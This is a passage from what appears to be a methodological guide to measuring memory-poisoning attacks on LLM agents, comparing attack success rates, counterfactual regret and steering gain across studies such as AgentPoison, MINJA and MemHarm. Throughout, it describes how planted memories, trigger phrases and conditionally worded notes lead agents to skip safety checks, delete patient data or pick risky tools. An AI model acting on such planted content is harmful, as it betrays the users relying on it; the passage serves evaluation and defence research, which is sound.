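Very easy questions cause the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Zhang and colleagues found that answers tended to change more on questions where the model was already uncertain. If an agent answers every question very confidently, a manipulation that would mislead it on harder questions may have no measurable effect. A useful test therefore includes questions that the agent usually, but not always, gets right.

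### Points or percentages?

The relative drop is the accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy. In the 200-question example, it is 9/80, or 11.25%. A report of "an 11% drop" could mean a fall from 80% to 71% if the drop is relative, or from 80% to 69% if it is in percentage points.

Absolute and relative drops can also rank agents differently. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, added or falsified information that agents receive while working. They altered four kinds of input: the user's request, written procedures, tool descriptions, and a fourth kind that included retrieved memory. They used two sets of tasks, APEX-Agents for professional work and Toolathlon for software tools. The table also includes two results from Piehl and colleagues, who planted one false answer per question in A-mem.

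| Comparison | Clean score | Altered score | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon, average of ten models | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |
| Kimi-K3 on Toolathlon | 32.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 28.1% |
| Hunyuan-3-High on Toolathlon | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% |
| GPT-oss with A-mem, simple recall (F1) | 37.90 | 19.32 | 18.58 | 49.0% |
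| Gemma 3 with A-mem, simple recall (F1) | 30.80 | 15.00 | 15.80 | 51.3% |

In each pair of rows, the row with the larger drop in points has the smaller relative drop. Xu and colleagues prefer relative drops because weak models would otherwise look robust when they just have little to lose. That is a good reason, but dividing by a low clean score also magnifies chance differences. Each model attempted 25 clean tasks per set, so Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16.0 represents four successes. Its relative drop would have been about 31% with one fewer clean success and about 58% with one more.

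A low baseline can also make a small gain look large as a percentage. On one category of questions, Llama 3.2's F1 with A-mem rose from 8.96 to 12.14 after Piehl and colleagues planted false answers. This is a relative improvement of 35%, but an absolute one of only about three points. When a paper reports both the clean and manipulated scores, readers can calculate the absolute and relative changes and judge whether the baseline is high enough to draw conclusions from.

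### When the failures are not equally bad

A harmless mistake and a dangerous one lower accuracy by the same amount. Peng and colleagues also ran their coding tasks with the crucial record removed instead of falsified. Without the record, the agent completed 45.3% of tasks correctly and safely, not much more than the 38.7% it completed with the false record. But it took an unsafe action in 9.3% of tasks without the record, compared with 42.7% with the false one. When the record was missing, the agent mostly failed because it couldn't finish the task.

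A correct result can also hide a harmful influence. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) traces how coding agents used individual memories. The agent still completed the task in 5 of the 16 episodes where a memory misled it, and it failed in 89 of the 383 episodes where a memory helped. In one case, a stored skill sent the agent to the wrong component, but the agent recovered and solved the problem. The final score doesn't show this detour, which might have caused the agent to fail a harder task.

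### Counterfactual memory regret

Zou and colleagues measure partial failures with what they call counterfactual memory regret. They list each task's requirements before the test, and loss is again the share of them the agent fails to meet.

The regret is the average difference in loss between matched runs:

regret = average of (loss with manipulated memory − loss with clean memory)

A regret of 0.10 means that the agent missed, on average, 10 percentage points more of the requirements under manipulation. In the email case described earlier, the manipulation changed only the recipient, so one of three requirements failed and the regret was 1/3. An all-or-nothing score would have fallen from 100% to 0%. If every task has a single requirement, as in a quiz, regret is the accuracy drop written as a fraction, which is 0.09 in the 200-question example.

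Regret can be negative, because manipulated memory sometimes improves results. It equals the probability that a result gets worse times the average drop when it does, minus the probability that a result improves times the average gain when it does. The same regret can therefore come from many small failures or a few complete ones.

The main experiment covered AgentDojo and customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop from another benchmark, τ³-bench. Zou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B with up to six kinds of memory, depending on the attack, and five repeats of each matched comparison. These are some of the results for GPT-4o in AgentDojo, with 95% intervals for regret:

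| Attack | Attack success rate | Regret | Benign utility drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 2.5% | −0.069 ± 0.033 | 4.2 points |
| MINJA | 13.6% | −0.097 ± 0.104 | 8.8 points |
| MemPoison | 6.7% | 0.008 ± 0.022 | 5.4 points |
| MemHarm | 62.5% | 0.611 ± 0.112 | 2.3 points |

AgentPoison had a positive attack success rate, yet the agent's average loss was 0.069 lower than with clean memory. The reason is how Zou and colleagues define attack success, which is one of several definitions in use. In AgentDojo, their rate is the share of all matched pairs in which the agent succeeded with clean memory and failed with manipulated memory (RW/N in the transition table). It excludes repaired tasks, which the agent failed with clean memory but completed with manipulated memory.

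Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and every task has one requirement. If 25 tasks go from success to failure and 94 go from failure to success, the attack success rate is 2.5% and the regret is (25 − 94)/1,000 = −0.069. The real tasks could have several requirements, so partial improvements may account for some of the gain.

It is less clear why AgentPoison's text helped. Some planted examples may have happened to be useful, and Zhang and colleagues showed that even meaningless text can correct wrong answers. However, the agent's success rate on the separate harmless tasks fell by 4.2 points. MINJA's regret is negative, but the interval includes zero, so this is not good evidence of an improvement.

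The two measures also rank attacks differently when both show harm. On the customer-service tasks, an attack called DrunkAgent had a slightly higher success rate against GPT-4o than MemHarm (70.0% versus 68.8%) but a lower regret (0.255 versus 0.347). This comparison is rough because DrunkAgent ran on only one of the six kinds of memory. On that kind alone, MemHarm's regret was 0.073 higher, with an interval that just included zero.

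A smaller experiment compares the measures more directly. Zou and colleagues kept the set of possible memory changes fixed and varied only the rule for choosing among them:

| Rule for choosing the memory change | Attack success rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.55% | 0.6830 |
| Highest success rate in earlier trials | 75.30% | 0.6958 |
| Highest regret in earlier trials | 71.28% | 0.7830 |

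Compared with random choice, choosing by success raised the success rate by 17.8 points but regret by only 0.013. Choosing by regret (third row) raised regret by 0.100 and still raised the success rate by almost 14 points. A ceiling therefore cannot explain why choosing by success added so little regret, even though the random changes were already very harmful and the scale ends at 1, which limited any further increase. A defence tested only against the attacks with the highest success rates could miss more damaging ones.

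In Zou and colleagues' removal check, taking the altered detail out of memory lowered regret by 0.34. Removing a comparable but irrelevant detail changed regret by −0.02, with an interval that included zero. MemHarm's regret averaged about 0.4 across the main experiment, so most of the harm probably came from the altered detail and very little from the disturbance of editing the memory.

The size of the regret still depends on which requirements the experimenter lists and how much each one counts. In the email example, sending confidential minutes to a stranger counts the same as forgetting the attachment. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of such choices by doubling the weight of tasks involving money, external tools or irreversible actions. In the AgentDojo comparisons used for this check, MemHarm remained the most harmful of the general attacks, and its regret with GPT-4o rose from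 0.568 to 0.614. An experimenter who cares mainly about dangerous actions should report their frequency separately, as Peng and colleagues did, because a rare but serious failure may barely change an average that includes many small ones.

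## What counts as a successful attack?

An attacker may want an agent to give a particular answer or take a particular action, whether or not its accuracy falls. The attack success rate (ASR) is meant to measure how often this happens, but researchers count different events as successes and use different denominators, so the same test can produce an ASR of 10% or 40%.

### One test, several rates

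In the 200-question example, suppose that every question has a planted option, which is always wrong, and that the agent's answer changed on 40 questions:

- 26 right answers became wrong, and 20 of these went to the planted option.
- 8 wrong answers became right.
- 6 wrong answers became different wrong answers, and 4 of these went to the planted option.

The agent therefore newly chose the planted option on 24 questions. A researcher could report any of these rates as the ASR:

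| Event | Denominator | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changed in any way | All 200 questions | 40/200 = 20% | How much did the manipulation disturb the answers? |
| A right answer turned wrong | All 200 questions | 26/200 = 13% | How much of the whole test did the manipulation spoil? |
| A right answer turned wrong | 160 initially right answers | 26/160 = 16.25% | How likely is a right answer to be spoiled? |
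| A right answer gave way to the planted option | All 200 questions | 20/200 = 10% | On how much of the test did the attacker's answer replace the truth? |
| A right answer gave way to the planted option | 160 initially right answers | 20/160 = 12.5% | How likely is a right answer to give way to the attacker's? |
| The agent newly chose the planted option | All 200 questions | 24/200 = 12% | How often did the attacker win an answer, whatever the agent chose before? |

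Suppose the agent retrieved the planted note on 60 questions, including those 24. Counting only the questions where retrieval worked gives a success rate of 24/60, or 40%. If retrieval itself counts as success, the rate is 60/200, or 30%.

The answer-change rate in the first row is a poor measure of attack success because it counts improvements. Of the 40 changes, 8 were corrections and 8 were switches to wrong options that the attacker had not planted. A manipulation that corrected all 40 of the agent's original mistakes and changed nothing else would also score 20%. The rate is still useful when reported as an answer-change rate, because it needs no answer key and so also works for recommendations and other choices with no single right answer.

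The 12% in the last row is the closest measure of success for an attacker who wants a particular answer, because it includes the four questions the agent was already getting wrong. The 13% is a better measure for an attacker who only wants to do damage.

### Saved records, retrieved records and actions

Some researchers count an attack as successful before the agent answers anything. In tests by Dash and colleagues, an attack succeeds when the agent saves the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of these saved instructions that influenced a later response.

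On OpenClaw, the agent saved planted text in 67.89% of cases when the text was worded to take effect after a routine user reply such as "yes", but in only 18.25% when it was an explicit command to remember something. Once saved, the text influenced later behaviour in 13.79% of cases with the conditional wording and 44.23% with the explicit command. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives 9.4% of all cases for the conditional wording and 8.1% for the explicit command. The two attacks therefore steered the agent about equally often, although the conditional wording had almost four times the attack success rate (ASR) when success meant saving the text.

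An attack can also have a high ASR but a low retrieval rate. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures ASR only on queries for which the agent retrieved the planted record. With the MemoryOS memory system, the agent retrieved it for at most 35.4% of queries on the attacker's topic, and the ASR reached 76.6%. Even if both maximums came from the same setup, the attack would have steered the agent on only about 27% of all queries on that topic.

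In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only when the agent's answer, plan, recommendation or choice of tool moves towards the attacker's aim. They use retrieval only to diagnose where an attack fails, because a retrieved memory may lack the full harmful content, for example if the agent summarised the text before saving it.

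A harmful action can also be an omission. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted false records that a safety check had been done, so that the agent would skip it. They report an attack success rate of up to 100% in tests with 50 trials. An agent may occasionally skip a check with clean memory too, so the number of skipped checks should be compared with the number in clean runs.

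In groups of agents, the result also depends on whether agents or tasks are counted. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) calculates its damage rate from individual agents' outputs. An output counts as damaged if the agent retrieved a planted memory and then failed the task, even if its answer was not the one the attacker wanted. The defence score is based on whole tasks, and in some of the tests a task counts as defended when at least half of the agents answer correctly. Under that rule, the two scores need not add up to 100%. If two of four agents are right and the other two fail after retrieving planted text, the damage rate is 50% and the defence score is 100%.

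### AgentPoison: retrieval, action and end result

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack on agent memory and reports separate success rates for three of its steps. The researchers placed a few harmful records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base, then tested the agent with queries containing a trigger, a short phrase chosen to make the search return those records. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3.

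| Agent | Test cases | Target action | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver (self-driving) | 250 | Decide on a sudden stop | The planned path strays too far from the correct one |
| ReAct (questions from the StrategyQA quiz) | 229 | Repeat a planted phrase while reasoning | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent (patient records) | 100 | Decide to delete a patient's data | A database deletion command |

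The retrieval rate, which averaged 81.2%, is the share of test cases in which every retrieved record was planted. The action rate averaged 59.4% and covers only the cases that met this condition. The end-result rate covers all test cases and averaged 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives an average "attack success rate" above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate. Readers who take it as the share of attacks that achieved their purpose will overestimate that share by almost 20 percentage points.

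The end result was also more common than the chain of steps leading to it. With Llama 3 and one of two search methods, EHRAgent retrieved only planted records in 100% of cases, took the target action in 21.5% and reached the end result in 65.6%. At least 44% of cases therefore ended in the harmful result without the target action. Some of these results may have come about by another route, and some might have occurred without any planted records. Chen and colleagues report no success rate for the agents without an attack, so their results cannot separate these explanations. (The percentages also do not fit 100 single trials, so the actual denominator is uncertain.)

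A missing clean-run rate matters most on StrategyQA, where the end result is a wrong or unhelpful answer, such as "I don't know", which agents also give without any attack. With Llama 3 and the same search method, the agent was right on 47.5% of questions without an attack, and the attack's end-result rate was 72.3%. If every wrong or unhelpful answer counted as a success, the clean-run rate would have been 52.5%, and the attack would have added about 20 points. This estimate may understate the attack's effect. In the same experiments, a rival attack scored 22.7% in a setup where the agent was wrong 49% of the time without an attack, so the researchers may have left some ordinary mistakes out of the count.

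### MINJA: the attacker's reasoning in the answer

MINJA is the query-only attack that Dong and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. It is designed to make the agent confuse two things, such as two patients, whenever a user mentions one of them. The researchers used nine such pairs in each of six settings.

The injection success rate is the share of the attacker's queries that led the agent to produce the intended faulty reasoning. The attacker sent 15 queries per pair, or 10 in the quiz. The researchers then asked 30 clean questions per pair, or 10 in the quiz, about the targeted person, product or term. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these clean questions on which the agent's response contained the faulty reasoning. The denominator includes questions asked after failed injections.

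| Agent and task | Model | Test questions | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patients in the MIMIC-III database | GPT-4 | 270 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medications in the eICU database | GPT-4 | 270 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, web shopping | GPT-4 | 270 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, web shopping | GPT-4o | 270 | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Quiz agent, MMLU | GPT-4 | 90 | 100% | 68.9% |
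| Quiz agent, MMLU | GPT-4o | 90 | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success give each row equal weight, although the quiz rows are based on a third as many questions as the others. The averages also don't show the large differences between pairs. In the quiz with GPT-4o, the ASR ranged from 30% to 100%. Each pair had ten questions, so a single response changed its ASR by ten points.

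Dong and colleagues judged the reasoning separately from whether the agent completed its task. In the quiz, the attack is meant to make the agent move its answer four letters forward in the alphabet, so that A becomes E. An agent with clean memory should almost never do this. An ordinary wrong answer does not count as a success, so this criterion is much stricter than the one AgentPoison uses on StrategyQA.

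### What later tests of the two attacks found

MINJA's success depends heavily on what else is in memory. In a further test on three pairs per task, Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 and kept the number of malicious ones the same. The ASR fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient task but stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. They suggest that patient queries are short and similar to one another, which makes the harmful records harder to retrieve. The drop from 62% to 6% that *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports with correct starting records also came from a patient task, so it may not apply to other kinds of agent.

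*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used MINJA to test a method for finding and removing harmful memories. Before the clean-up, the ASR with GPT-4o was 70.0% on quiz questions, almost the same as the original 68.9%, and 83.3% on web shopping. The two figures appear in the same column of results, but the quiz ASR counts any wrong answer to an attacked question, while the web-shopping ASR counts only cases in which the agent did what the attacker chose. After the clean-up both fell to 0%, which for the quiz means that the agent answered every attacked question correctly.

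When Zou and colleagues retested both attacks with GPT-4o, each had an attack success rate of 60.0% on the customer-service tasks, compared with 2.5% for AgentPoison and 13.6% for MINJA on AgentDojo. Both benchmarks count cases where the attack turned a success into a failure, but the AgentDojo rate divides them by all pairs of runs, while the customer-service rate divides them by only the pairs in which the clean run succeeded.

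The change in denominator explains little of the gap. GPT-4o completed 73.8% of a separate set of harmless AgentDojo tasks with clean memory. If its clean success rate on the attacked tasks was similar, counting only the initially successful pairs would raise AgentPoison's ASR to about 3.4% and MINJA's to about 18%. Most of the gap must come from the tasks or from how the attacks worked on them.

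The AgentDojo retest differed from the original experiments, so its low figures do not show that the original results were wrong. AgentPoison could write directly to the database in the original experiments but not in the retest. What counted as success also differed, because both attacks were built to produce a particular target, which an agent can pursue without failing the task. In a comparison based on the test cases of Dash and colleagues, the same paper uses "ASR" in yet another sense, to mean the share of planted texts that the agent saved.

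### Which cases belong in the denominator

Counting only the questions that the agent answered correctly before the attack excludes mistakes it would have made anyway, but the result then describes only part of the test. In the 200-question example, this leaves out 40 questions, including 4 on which the agent switched to the planted option.

The discarded questions are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that are hard for the agent, where its answers are probably least stable. The remaining questions differ between agents of different ability. Out of 200 questions, 196 remain for an agent with 98% clean accuracy, while 120 remain for one with 60%, most of them probably easy. Comparing two agents only on questions that both got right ensures that they are tested on the same questions, but it discards even more.

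If an attack counts as successful when it turns a right answer wrong, dividing by all questions makes weak agents look robust, because they have fewer right answers to lose. The accuracy drop has the same drawback. Readers can work out both versions of the rate if the paper gives the counts.

A restricted denominator can also be zero. If an agent never saves the planted text, the rate at which it acts on saved text cannot be calculated. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests that follows planted content from storage to its consequences and repair, treats such a rate as undefined. Zou and colleagues set the rate to zero in their comparison based on saved texts. Undefined is the better choice, because an agent that saved the planted text and then resisted it every time would also score zero.

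### Refusals and unclear answers

An agent may notice that a planted note conflicts with what it knows and decline to answer. The refusal counts as a mistake when measuring accuracy. AgentPoison also defines an "I don't know" on StrategyQA as a successful attack, but it would be a failed attack if only planted answers were counted. The right definition depends on the attacker's aim, because a refusal doesn't help someone promote a product but does help someone who wants to make the agent useless.

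Refusals therefore need their own category, reported for both runs. An attack that never produces its planted answer may still make the agent refuse many questions it used to answer, which harms users without raising the ASR.

Unreadable answers need a category too. In the MINJA quiz, the attacker wants the agent to answer E, but a scoring program that accepts only A to D would reject E as unreadable. If the experimenter then dropped unreadable answers, the result would leave out the attack's successes. The experimenter can avoid this by sorting every answer as right, planted, otherwise wrong, refused or unreadable, and checking a sample of the unreadable ones by hand.

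### A default way to report success

A reported attack success rate (ASR) should come with the event that counts as success, the denominator, and the rate of the same event in clean runs. For example, "The agent skipped the identity check in 18 of 50 manipulated runs and in 3 of 50 clean runs" is much more informative than "The attack success rate was 36%". The best default denominator is all test cases, with rates for smaller groups given alongside. If the attacker had several tries at each case, the report should also give the number of tries, since more tries make at least one success more likely.

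A single clean run can't provide a baseline for changes, such as a right answer turning wrong, because detecting a change requires two runs. The baseline is how often the same change occurs in the repeated clean run or the placebo run. If 26 right answers turn wrong under manipulation and 5 turn wrong in the repeated clean run, the experimenter should report both counts.

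## How can one tell that the agent favours the planted option?

Suppose someone plants a note recommending a particular fitness watch, and the agent then buys that watch in 45% of shopping trials. This figure alone does not show that the note worked, because the agent may have often chosen the watch without it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, offered eight watches to three models without planting anything. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. If all three chose it in 45% of trials after a manipulation, the rate would have risen by about 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and stayed the same for Claude Sonnet 4.

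In a quiz, the planted option can sometimes be the correct answer. If the planted option is C, an agent that knows every answer still picks C wherever C is correct, whatever its memory contains.

### Steering gain

Steering gain is the planted option's share of the agent's choices in the manipulated run minus its share in the clean run. It therefore leaves out the choices that the agent would have made anyway.

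In the 200-question example, where the planted option is always wrong, the agent chose it on 10 questions in the clean run and on 32 in the manipulated run. Its share rose from 5% to 16%, a gain of 11 percentage points. The 22 extra choices consist of 24 arrivals, where the agent newly chose the planted option, minus 2 departures, where it had chosen that option before and now chose another:

steering gain = (arrivals − departures)/N = (24 − 2)/200 = 0.11

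Switches towards the planted option and switches away from it can cancel out. If a cue moves a model towards the suggested answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half, the net difference is zero although every answer changed. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts switches towards a suggested answer, switches away from it and the total separately. An agent could switch away from the planted option because it finds the planted note suspicious.

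The gain cannot exceed 1 minus the clean-run share, which is 95 points in the example. An option that the agent already picks 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. The starting share also matters well below this ceiling, as a result from Allouah and colleagues illustrates. They attached an "Overall Pick" badge to randomly chosen products and estimated how much it multiplied the odds of a purchase. For Claude Sonnet 4, the factor k was about 2.9. A product with share p then has the new share kp/(1 − p + kp):

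| Share without the badge | Share with the badge | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 24.3% | 14.3 points |
| 50% | 74.3% | 24.3 points |
| 90% | 96.3% | 6.3 points |

The paper gives the 10% case, and the other rows follow from the same formula. The same influence on the agent can produce a gain of 2 or 24 points, so reports of a steering gain should always include the clean-run share.

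If the planted option is sometimes correct, the gain needs a second version, restricted to questions where that option is wrong. Suppose that a manipulation promotes the letter C in a different 200-question quiz, where C is correct on 50 questions:

| | C chosen in the clean run | C chosen in the manipulated run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is correct (50 questions) | 40 | 48 | 16 points |
| C is wrong (150 questions) | 10 | 25 | 10 points |
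| All questions | 50 | 73 | 11.5 points |

The restricted gain is 10 points. It is the better evidence of harmful steering because improvement at the quiz can't explain it. If 12 of the 15 extra wrong choices replaced correct answers, the agent lost 12 correct answers and gained 8, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points.

### A false fact or a habit of answering C?

Two different manipulations can make an agent choose option C more often. A false fact makes the content of C look true, such as a note that Sydney is the capital of Australia when Sydney is option C. Past examples that all have the answer C make the letter itself look like the usual answer, whatever the option's content.

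Shuffling the options separates them, because Sydney then appears beside different letters:

| Position of Sydney | Answer if the agent believes the false fact | Answer if the agent copies the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | B | C |
| C | C | C |
| D | D | C |

An experimenter who always lists Sydney third sees only the row in which both explanations predict the same choice, and so can't tell them apart. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), an early use of this test, found that most of its models chose option A, which stood for "Yes". Shuffling the options showed that 11 of 13 models were following the letter rather than the content.

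If both runs use the same shuffles, the experimenter can calculate one steering gain for Sydney, regardless of its letter, and another for the letter C, regardless of which option it labels. A real agent may show both gains.

The second part of the test is to rotate the target. For a letter habit, one prepares four manipulated memories, with examples whose answers are always A, always B, always C or always D, and measures each letter's gain under its own examples. If the agent always picks an option, the clean-run shares of the four letters add up to 100%, so their average is 25% however strongly the agent prefers one of them. The average gain is therefore the average share of the promoted letters minus 25 points. On questions where the promoted letter is wrong, the average clean-run share is instead (1 − accuracy)/3, or 6.7% for an agent that is right 80% of the time.

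If only option A gains when promoted, the examples may just be strengthening an existing preference for A. The false facts planted in memory should be rotated too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For the capital of Australia, Sydney is more tempting than Perth. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to pairs of products. Half of the agents were nudged towards one set of products and half towards the other, so if the nudge had no effect, agents would choose the promoted product 50% of the time, even if one set was more attractive.

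Shuffling the content of the options leaves the letter C in third place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that moving the correct answer around therefore cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list. Printing the labels in another order, such as C, A, D, B, separates the two. Reading what the agent stored also helps, because a note stating that "the answer is C" would make the agent choose C even if it had no preference for that letter.

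The answer key also needs checking, particularly if a language model wrote the quiz. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions place the correct answers unevenly, and that most models tend towards option A in mathematics. With such a key, a manipulation that promotes A could raise accuracy.

### Letter preferences in language models

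Research on this problem predates agent memory. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reported that models learning a task from examples in the prompt favour answers that are common among the examples and answers that appear near the end of the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to a fixed position on every question, and models' accuracy fluctuated dramatically.

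Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. They placed the correct answer at A for the whole MMLU quiz, then at B, C and D, and calculated the gap between the best and worst accuracy. These are the gaps in percentage points for English questions, with the models' extended "thinking" mode switched off:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer | Step-by-step answer after five examples |
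|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models and step-by-step answers mostly reduce the gap, though GPT-5.2 had its widest gap in the last column. The second column matters most for memory, because stored examples can work like examples in a prompt. Five examples made DeepSeek-V3.2 much more sensitive to position. Li and colleagues suggest that such effects may arise partly because the answer letters in the examples are unevenly spread.

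With step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2's gap was much larger in Chinese (20.8 points) than in English (3.6 points). Thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across positions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) also found that shuffling the options of a law school admission test had no meaningful effect on eight reasoning models. Six of those models answered at least 92% of the questions correctly with the options in their original order, so they made few errors that a letter preference could have influenced.

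These experiments mostly concern preferences a model already has. Studies of whether past answers can teach it a new preference are more relevant to memory, but the evidence is mixed. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made up 1,000 questions from random words, each with four meaningless options, and randomly chose one option as correct. They then put the "correct" option in the same position in the test questions and in five preceding examples. An agent that ignored the examples would score about 25%. Some of the 13 open models scored over 95%, and none averaged below 40%. Some referred to the earlier answers in their reasoning.

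The researchers then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer. Median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, depending on the model, although some models still scored around 50%. This format reduces letter copying, so it suits tests of false facts but is a poor choice for measuring letter copying itself.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found almost no effect when they showed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three examples with the answer B, followed by real medical questions whose correct answer was not B. The models picked B in 1–2% of cases. There is no matching clean-run figure for wrong B answers, but the examples cannot have raised that rate by more than 2 points, because it cannot start below zero. The same models followed an explicit false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", in 74–85%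 of cases.

With random words, a model has only the pattern to guide its answer, whereas the three medical models already answered 86–92% of their questions correctly. Examples probably matter most when the agent is unsure of the content. The two experiments also used different models and different numbers of examples, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference. Neither experiment stored the examples in an agent's memory, whereas Sakib and Das did so in their option-C test.

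### Choosing among tools

The planted option can also be a tool. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 36 tools from each of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They gave each tool a safe and a risky variant, and planted a lasting preference for the risky one through ordinary interaction. Before each test task they cleared the conversation, so only the memory remained. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

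| Memory | Risky variant chosen |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0% |
| Harmless text added | 0% |
| Preference for the risky variant planted | 97.2–100% |

The steering gain was thus 97.2 to 100 points out of a possible 100. The zero in the second row shows that not just any retrieved memory would have had this effect. But the set-up favoured a large gain in two ways. The agent was instructed to prefer the safe variant, and the risky one carried a harmful label, which helps to explain why the risky variant's share was zero in clean runs. The instructions also ranked stored preferences above default guidelines, which made the agent more likely to follow the planted text.

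Xu, Zhu and colleagues varied these conditions. Without the sentence about stored preferences, the agents still chose the risky variant in 94.4–100% of cases on LangChain. They chose it in 100% of cases when the instruction to prefer the safe variant was removed, and also when the label was neutral. But the paper reports no clean runs for these variations. If an agent with no reason to prefer the safe variant chose the risky one half the time anyway, 100% would be a gain of only 50 percentage points.

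How the instructions ranked memory strongly affected some agents' choices. When the researchers stored system rules separately from user preferences and told the agent that the rules took priority, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on LangChain chose the risky variant in 2.8% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash on LlamaIndex still chose it in 100%.

When the tools are equally suitable, clean-run shares are rarely a simple 0%. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models choosing among tools with the same function tend to favour either a particular tool or a position in the list, and a few favour both. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, studied such choices with tools described in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They rotated the order of the tools and changed one part of the description at a time.

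When two order-placing tools differed only in name, all five models picked the one listed first in 92–100% of trials. If a memory test always listed the planted tool first, the manipulation would have almost no room to increase how often the models chose it. Small details of a tool's description also affected the choice. When two email tools did the same job but one called the recipient field "to" and the other "recipient_id", the models chose the "recipient_id" tool in only 1–10% of trials.

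When the request asked for a copy to another recipient and only one email tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. A test of steering therefore needs requests that every candidate tool can fulfil, with each tool appearing equally often in each position. Reporting the gain from the planted text separately for each position would show whether the text works only when the tool is already near the top.

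### Choosing among products

Position matters in shops as well, but the best position varies by model. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four, and shuffled them between trials. All three models they tested favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude Sonnet 4 had a 4.5% chance of selecting a product in the bottom right corner, it would be about five times as likely to select the same product in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did not reduce these preferences much.

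After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom one. How often an earlier version of a model picks each option in clean runs is therefore not a valid baseline for a later version.

One of their experiments in effect measures a steering gain, although it changed a product's description rather than the agent's memory. They recorded purchases over 200 trials, had another model rewrite the description of one randomly chosen product, and repeated the trials with identical shuffles. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the combinations of model and product category showed no statistically significant change, while the largest gain was 23.6 points.

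The same procedure works for memory if the experimenter plants a preference instead of rewriting the description. *ShadowMerge* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, uses a suitable task that instructs the agent to choose one product from a list and apply relevant preference rules from shared memory. The instruction to apply these rules must also appear in the clean run, because it may change how much weight the agent gives to memory.

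The competing products also affect the gain. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), when Claude Sonnet 4 chose among three products, having the highest rating raised a product's share by 73.9 points, compared with 25.1 for a nudge. According to the study, nudges have less room to change the choice when ratings affect it so strongly. A planted preference tested only against a much better-rated product could therefore look harmless, yet still decide the choice between more evenly matched products.

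### When the planted option gains but accuracy does not fall

An agent can choose a planted option more often with little or no loss of accuracy, as in the quiz where C gained 11.5 points. When the agent chooses among tools or products, accuracy often doesn't apply, because several options would satisfy the request.

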